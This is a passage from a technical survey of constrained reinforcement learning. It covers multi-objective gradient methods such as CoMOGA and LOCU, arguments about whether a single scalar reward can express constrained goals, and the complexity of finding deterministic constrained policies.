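LP3, which Sandy Huang and colleagues presented at the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning, treats constraints as further objectives and learns during training which preferences satisfy them. According to *Safe and Balanced* (2024), a preference in LP3 sets how far each objective may move the policy, measured by KL divergence, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change its influence. But LP3 also raises or lowers each constraint's weight according to whether the policy violates that constraint. *Safe and Balanced* therefore describes it as a primal-dual approach, and Kim and colleagues say it amounts to the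 Lagrangian method. Using a separate preference for each objective doesn't remove the interaction that causes cycling.

### Combining the gradients

Kim and colleagues' method, CoMOGA, looks for an update that improves every objective at once. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$, $b_k$ the gradient of constraint reward $k$, and $e_i$ the largest predicted gain in objective $i$ from a step of the permitted size. Given preferences $\omega_i$ that add up to 1, CoMOGA finds the shortest step $\Delta$ for which

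$$g_i\cdot\Delta \ge \omega_i e_i \;\text{ for every objective}, \qquad V_k + b_k\cdot\Delta \ge \theta_k \;\text{ for every constraint},$$

and shortens it if it exceeds the permitted size. If the current policy violates a constraint, CoMOGA drops the conditions on the objectives and works only on the constraints.

For example, suppose two objectives have gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, with equal preferences and steps of length 1. A step along the weighted sum of the gradients improves the first objective by 9.96 but reduces the second by 0.53. CoMOGA's step improves the first by 4.47 and the second by 0.45.

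CoMOGA has trouble when no step can improve every objective. Suppose a policy chooses between an action that earns $(10,0)$ and one that earns $(0,10)$. Any change helps one objective and hurts the other, so CoMOGA stays at its starting policy whatever preference the user gives. That policy is on the Pareto front, which is all the convergence theorem guarantees. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cover only a narrow part of the front.

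In simulation, CoMOGA controlled two-legged and four-legged robots that had to follow speed commands while saving energy. Three constraints governed balance, height and the timing of the feet. CoMOGA satisfied all three and had the largest hypervolume on both robots. LP3 did about as well on the four-legged robot but worse on the two-legged one. In four navigation tasks, CoMOGA met every constraint and had the largest hypervolume, while LP3 violated constraints in at least one task.

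In the most informative test, Kim and colleagues changed only how CoMOGA handles constraints, using Lagrange multipliers instead. Constraint satisfaction on the walking robots became unstable. When they kept CoMOGA's constraint handling but combined the objectives in a weighted sum, training stayed safe but had a smaller hypervolume. This suggests that the multipliers caused the instability, although better tuning might have reduced it. *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* (2024) uses CoMOPPO, a simpler version of CoMOGA.

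### Many constraints at once

When several constraints have nearly parallel gradients, small errors can greatly change the step that a gradient method calculates. Lim and Yoo's LOCU simplifies the local problem before solving it. It first drops any constraint with more slack than a step of the permitted size could use up. It then groups nearly parallel gradients and builds a set of perpendicular axes from the objective's gradient and one gradient per group. All the remaining constraints still apply, but the problem now has only a few variables. If the policy violates some constraints, LOCU looks for a step that reduces all those violations without breaking the constraints that already hold.

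Lim and Yoo compared LOCU with CRPO, a variant called PCRPO that switches more gradually, and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO (an older trust-region algorithm) with PID multipliers. In the first tasks, a ball, a car and a drone had to follow a circle while respecting a boundary and a speed limit. LOCU met every limit. The PPO versions often failed to follow the circle, so Lim and Yoo left them out of later tests. When they tightened the constraints or added near-duplicate constraints, LOCU lost around 21 percent of its return in both settings. The other methods lost 26 to 49 percent in one setting and 13 to 32 percent in the other, with frequent violations. Some Lagrangian agents kept more of their return than LOCU but satisfied the constraints less reliably.

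On walking robots with three constraints, LOCU and SDAC(A), another trust-region method, had the best returns and stayed within every limit. PCRPO did not converge reliably, so avoiding multipliers does not guarantee stable training. With six constraints on the two-legged robot, SDAC(A) also failed. Its recovery step put most of the weight on constraints with weak gradients, such as energy use, while body tilt and height exceeded their limits by a factor of about 30. A more accurate solver helped only partly, and it flagged only 2 of roughly 24,900 updates as inaccurate. Lim and Yoo conclude that the local problem itself was badly conditioned.

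These are the developers' own comparisons, with five training runs per method. On the circle tasks, each result also averages the last five saved policies from a run, which can hide oscillation. LOCU controls each local step but, like CPO, has no proof that training reaches the constrained optimum.

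## Expected-value constraints, randomised policies and the reward hypothesis

Every method so far that reliably finds a constrained optimum uses something besides one fixed reward, such as a threshold, a penalty on the policy as a whole, or weights that change during training. This raises a difficulty for the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

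In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári reads the hypothesis either as advice to concentrate on single-objective problems because that speeds up research, or as a claim that one reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. He concludes that value constraints limit the claim. The optimal policy in the two-state example has to randomise, so no fixed reward makes it the only optimal policy. A reward that depended on the whole history wouldn't help either, because only the first step counts in that example.

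The research advice holds up better than the claim. Single-reward algorithms still handle most of a constrained problem, as long as another loop keeps adjusting the weights. Szepesvári takes this as a reason to understand simple problems thoroughly before moving on to complicated ones.

### A preference that violates independence

Expected utility theory gives a sharper test of the claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries (choices with uncertain outcomes) meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition, independence, requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C.

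A constrained preference can break this rule. Suppose the constraint is $V_1 \ge 0$, and the options are A with values $(V_0,V_1) = (0,0)$, B with $(1,-1)$ and C with $(0,1)$.

| Option | $V_0$ | $V_1$ | Constraint $V_1 \ge 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | met |
| B | 1 | −1 | violated |
| Half A, half C | 0 | 0.5 | met |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | met |

A beats B because B is infeasible. When each is mixed with C, both mixtures are feasible, because the slack in C offsets the violation in B, and the mixture containing B earns more reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) gives a similar example with four possible histories.

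Independence also implies that a lottery can't be strictly better than all its outcomes, since its expected utility is an average of theirs. Yet a CMDP often ranks a lottery above all its outcomes, which no weighted sum can do. In the one-state example, where $x$ is the probability of the costly action that satisfies the constraint, $x = \tfrac12$ is better than both $x = 0$, which is infeasible, and $x = 1$, which has twice the expected cost.

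Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, justify independence by asking us to imagine that someone has already tossed a coin but hasn't shown us the result. Both lotteries give C on heads, but on tails one gives A and the other gives B. We prefer A to B, so it seems reasonable to choose the lottery with A in it.

The same reasoning counts against the constrained optimum in the two-state example. Before the starting state is known, the policy of staying on the left with probability 2/3 has an expected $V_1$ of 0. Once the process has started on the left, the same policy has an expected $V_1$ of $-1/3$, and anyone who solved the problem again from there would choose always to stay. The original policy met the threshold only because the process might have started on the right, where $V_1 = 1$.

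If an emissions allowance covers a whole year, a clean month can make up for a dirty one because the factory can use the slack. This trade is harder to defend when there is only one run, because a person harmed after the process starts on the left does not benefit from the chance that it could have started on the right.

### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Bowling and colleagues ask exactly when the hypothesis is true. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. The reward and the discount factor may depend only on the latest observation and action, so the discount factor need not be constant. They prove that a reward of this kind can represent the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

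Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

- completeness: any two options are comparable;
- transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle;
- independence, as above;
- continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already guarantee a reward of a sort, because one can pay the agent at each step for the change in the utility of its history. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence. Suppose two futures differ in utility by 10. If the same transition $t$ comes before both, the axiom requires the difference to become $10\,\gamma(t)$, whatever the two futures are. The utility of a history then splits into

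$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed in front of it.

Constrained preferences violate continuity as well as independence. (Bowling and colleagues' continuity example mistakenly treats a history with a constraint reward of 1 as infeasible, but their claim is right.) For example, options worth $(0.5, 0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ are ranked in that order. Any lottery between the first and last that gives the last a positive probability has a negative $V_1$, so it is infeasible and worse than $(0,0)$. If that probability is zero, the lottery is the first option, which is better than $(0,0)$, so no probability makes the lottery exactly as good as $(0,0)$.

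A defender of the hypothesis can therefore say that an expected-value constraint isn't a rational goal, while someone who thinks such constraints are sensible can use the same theorem to reject the axioms. Allowing an expected-value threshold requires giving up both continuity and independence. A strict ranking of objectives satisfies independence, so it requires giving up only continuity, which Bowling and colleagues note Hausner did in 1953 to get utilities with several dimensions.

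Alternatively, the threshold may stand in for an unstated exchange rate between money and time. If the commuter values a euro at 2.5 minutes, driving and taking the subway are equally good, and it doesn't matter which one a solver returns. The tie at the optimal multiplier is a problem only if staying within the 60-euro budget is itself part of the goal.

### A reward that changes during learning

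The argument so far concerns a fixed reward. Zahavy and colleagues showed how to reach convex goals, including those of a CMDP, with a reward that changes. Their method is a game between a policy and a second algorithm that sets the rewards:

1. The second algorithm looks at the occupancy measures of all the policies so far and sets a new reward.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy for that reward.
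3. After many rounds, the method returns the average of the occupancy measures.

If the goal is to use two actions equally often, one version of the method rewards each action with minus the logarithm of its share so far. When the first action's share is 60 percent, the rewards are 0.51 and 0.92, so the next policy always takes the second action. Each policy can be deterministic, yet the average approaches an even split. For a CMDP, this is the primal-dual method again. With suitable algorithms on both sides, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds.

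Sutton's wording of the reward hypothesis requires only a "received scalar signal", and the agent does maximise one at every moment. But the goal is in the rule that produces the signal, and for a CMDP that rule contains the thresholds. This makes a good argument that algorithms for maximising reward are enough, but a much weaker argument that a reward function can express the goal. The guarantee also covers the average policy, so all the difficulties of deploying one remain.

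### Tasks that no fixed reward expresses

How much a fixed reward can express depends heavily on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just one desired policy, and that policy is memoryless and deterministic, a suitable reward always exists. One example is a reward of 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. This covers every CMDP with such an optimal policy, but the construction isn't much use because the designer has to solve the CMDP before writing down the reward.

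They mainly use a stricter definition, in which a task is a ranking of all policies, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. They consider goals that rank policies by their values on several rewards. They prove that if any fixed reward gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. They compare this to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining the preferences of a group, in which the group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

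For constrained goals, Skalse and Abate rank infeasible policies by the constraint reward and feasible ones by the objective. In the one-state example, a policy then improves as $x$ rises to one half and gets worse afterwards. The value of a fixed reward is linear in $x$, so it cannot rise and then fall as this ranking requires. They prove that the same failure occurs in every constrained problem of this type, apart from degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

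Their definition requires a reward to rank even terrible policies correctly, whereas a designer might care only that training ends with a good one. So the theorem refutes the claim that a reward can reproduce a constrained ranking, but it doesn't show that every reward leads to a bad policy.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks no fixed reward can express. In an example similar to one of theirs, a process alternates between two states whatever the agent does, there are two actions, and the designer accepts only the policies that take different actions in the two states. If both of those policies are optimal for some reward, then both actions must be optimal in each state. The two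 policies that always repeat one action are therefore optimal as well, although the designer rejects them.

Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. The more the acceptable policies differed, the fewer sets a reward could express. They also give polynomial-time algorithms, based on linear programming, that find a suitable reward or report that none exists, but these need a complete description of the environment. A task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

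Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, so their result doesn't cover the randomised optimum of a CMDP. The cause is also different, since Bowling and colleagues trace the alternating kind of example to the fifth axiom. Adding the agent's last action to the state can repair such an example, because a reward can then favour switching, but extra memory can't repair a preference that violates independence.

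Thresholds can select the acceptable policies in this example, although no single reward can. Let $r_1$ be 1 for the second action and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Always taking the second action gives $V_1 = 10$ and never taking it gives 0, while the two acceptable policies give 5.26 and 4.74. Of the four deterministic policies, exactly these two satisfy the requirement that $V_1$ be between 4 and 6. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

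### Safe on average

Being able to express a constrained goal is only useful if it's the right goal. An expected-value constraint controls the average over runs, and policies with the same average can behave very differently within a run. Here are three ways for the commuter to meet the discounted budget of 60 euros:

| Rule | Average minutes saved | Average spending | Spending in a single run | Runs over budget |
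|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss one coin, then always drive or never drive | 100 | 60 | 20 or 100 | half |
| Toss a coin every morning | 100 | 60 | 60, give or take about 9 | half |
| Drive on the first six mornings and the twelfth only | 99.99 | 59.995 | 59.995 | none |

All three satisfy the CMDP, and its objective can't tell the first two apart. The third needs no coin, only a commuter who can count days, and it gives up almost nothing. So part of the need for randomisation comes from insisting on memoryless policies. (Counting doesn't help when only the first step matters, as in the two-state example.)

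Going over a financial budget in some runs may be fine. But if the constraint is an average of at most one injury per run, a policy that causes no injuries in 99 percent of runs and 100 injuries in each of the rest is also feasible.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad run instead. If the commuter may exceed the budget in at most 10 percent of runs, the best plan is to drive every day in a randomly chosen 10 percent of runs and follow the counting rule in the others. This saves 110 minutes on average. But whenever the commuter overspends, it is by 40 euros, because the constraint does not limit the size of the overspend.

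Another option is to constrain the expected utility of the total, with a utility that penalises large overspending more heavily. Requiring the average of squared spending to be at most 3,600 would rule out the single coin toss, which averages 5,200, and the daily coin toss, which averages about 3,684. The counting rule just meets the limit. However, no per-step reward on the original states adds up to squared spending. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two rewards' totals rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, those totals differ only by a positive factor and a constant. An algorithm therefore has to add the spending so far to the state. A chance or utility constraint can also still violate independence, because it sets a threshold on an average over runs.

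When a limit must hold in every run rather than in expectation, slack in one run can't offset a violation in another, so a randomised policy that could break the limit is forbidden. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a cost limit that the agent must respect at every moment. It proves that for any randomised policy, some deterministic policy earns at least as much reward without a higher cumulative cost at any time. However, solving the problem exactly is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Taking an item corresponds to receiving its value as reward and incurring its weight as cost.

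### Doing without the coin

Randomisation itself also raises concerns about accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Szepesvári gives the example of a website where dice decide what each customer sees, and the same concerns apply to self-driving cars. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would let engineers replay a decision, but a random number is still a poor explanation for why a car didn't brake. The problem is limited because some optimal policy randomises in no more states than there are constraints.

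Nobody expects an efficient method for finding the best memoryless deterministic policy in every case, because even deciding whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard. Szepesvári credits this result to a 2000 paper by Feinberg and proves it using Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, and deciding whether a network has one is a classic NP-complete problem.

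The proof turns the network into a decision process. Each of the $N$ points becomes a state, and each outgoing link becomes an action. The agent starts at a chosen point $s_0$ and earns 1 every time it leaves $s_0$, with a discount factor of one half. A deterministic policy always leaves a point by the same link, so it either never returns to $s_0$, which gives a value of 1, or returns every $m$ steps, which gives

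$$V_1 = 1 + 2^{-m} + 2^{-2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-2^{-m}}.$$

It can't visit any other point twice before returning, so $m$ is at most $N$. We can require $V_1$ to equal $1/(1-2^{-N})$ with two constraints, one for "at least" and another, on the negated reward, for "at most". Only a policy with $m = N$ satisfies both, and its route is a Hamiltonian cycle. Finding a feasible deterministic policy would therefore solve the network problem.

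Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can meet the target without any such route. With four points, the target is $16/15$. Going back and forth between $s_0$ and a neighbour gives $4/3$, and never returning to $s_0$ gives $1$, so a policy that does the first in a fifth of runs and the second in the rest averages exactly $16/15$. Linear programming can find such mixtures easily.

The proof also depends on extremely precise thresholds. With 30 points, the values for $m = 29$ and $m = 30$ differ by about one part in a billion, which no practical constraint would need to distinguish, so the proof doesn't rule out efficient approximation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents an algorithm that computes near-optimal deterministic policies in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required.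 The algorithm handles expected-value constraints, limits that hold with probability one, and limits that hold at every moment. It rounds quantities so that dynamic programming has fewer cases to consider.

"Near-optimal" here means close to the best deterministic policy, which may be far from the best randomised one. In the two-state example, the best deterministic policy earns half as much reward. A faster algorithm can't recover that loss, so a designer who rules out randomisation has to decide whether accountability is worth the lost reward.
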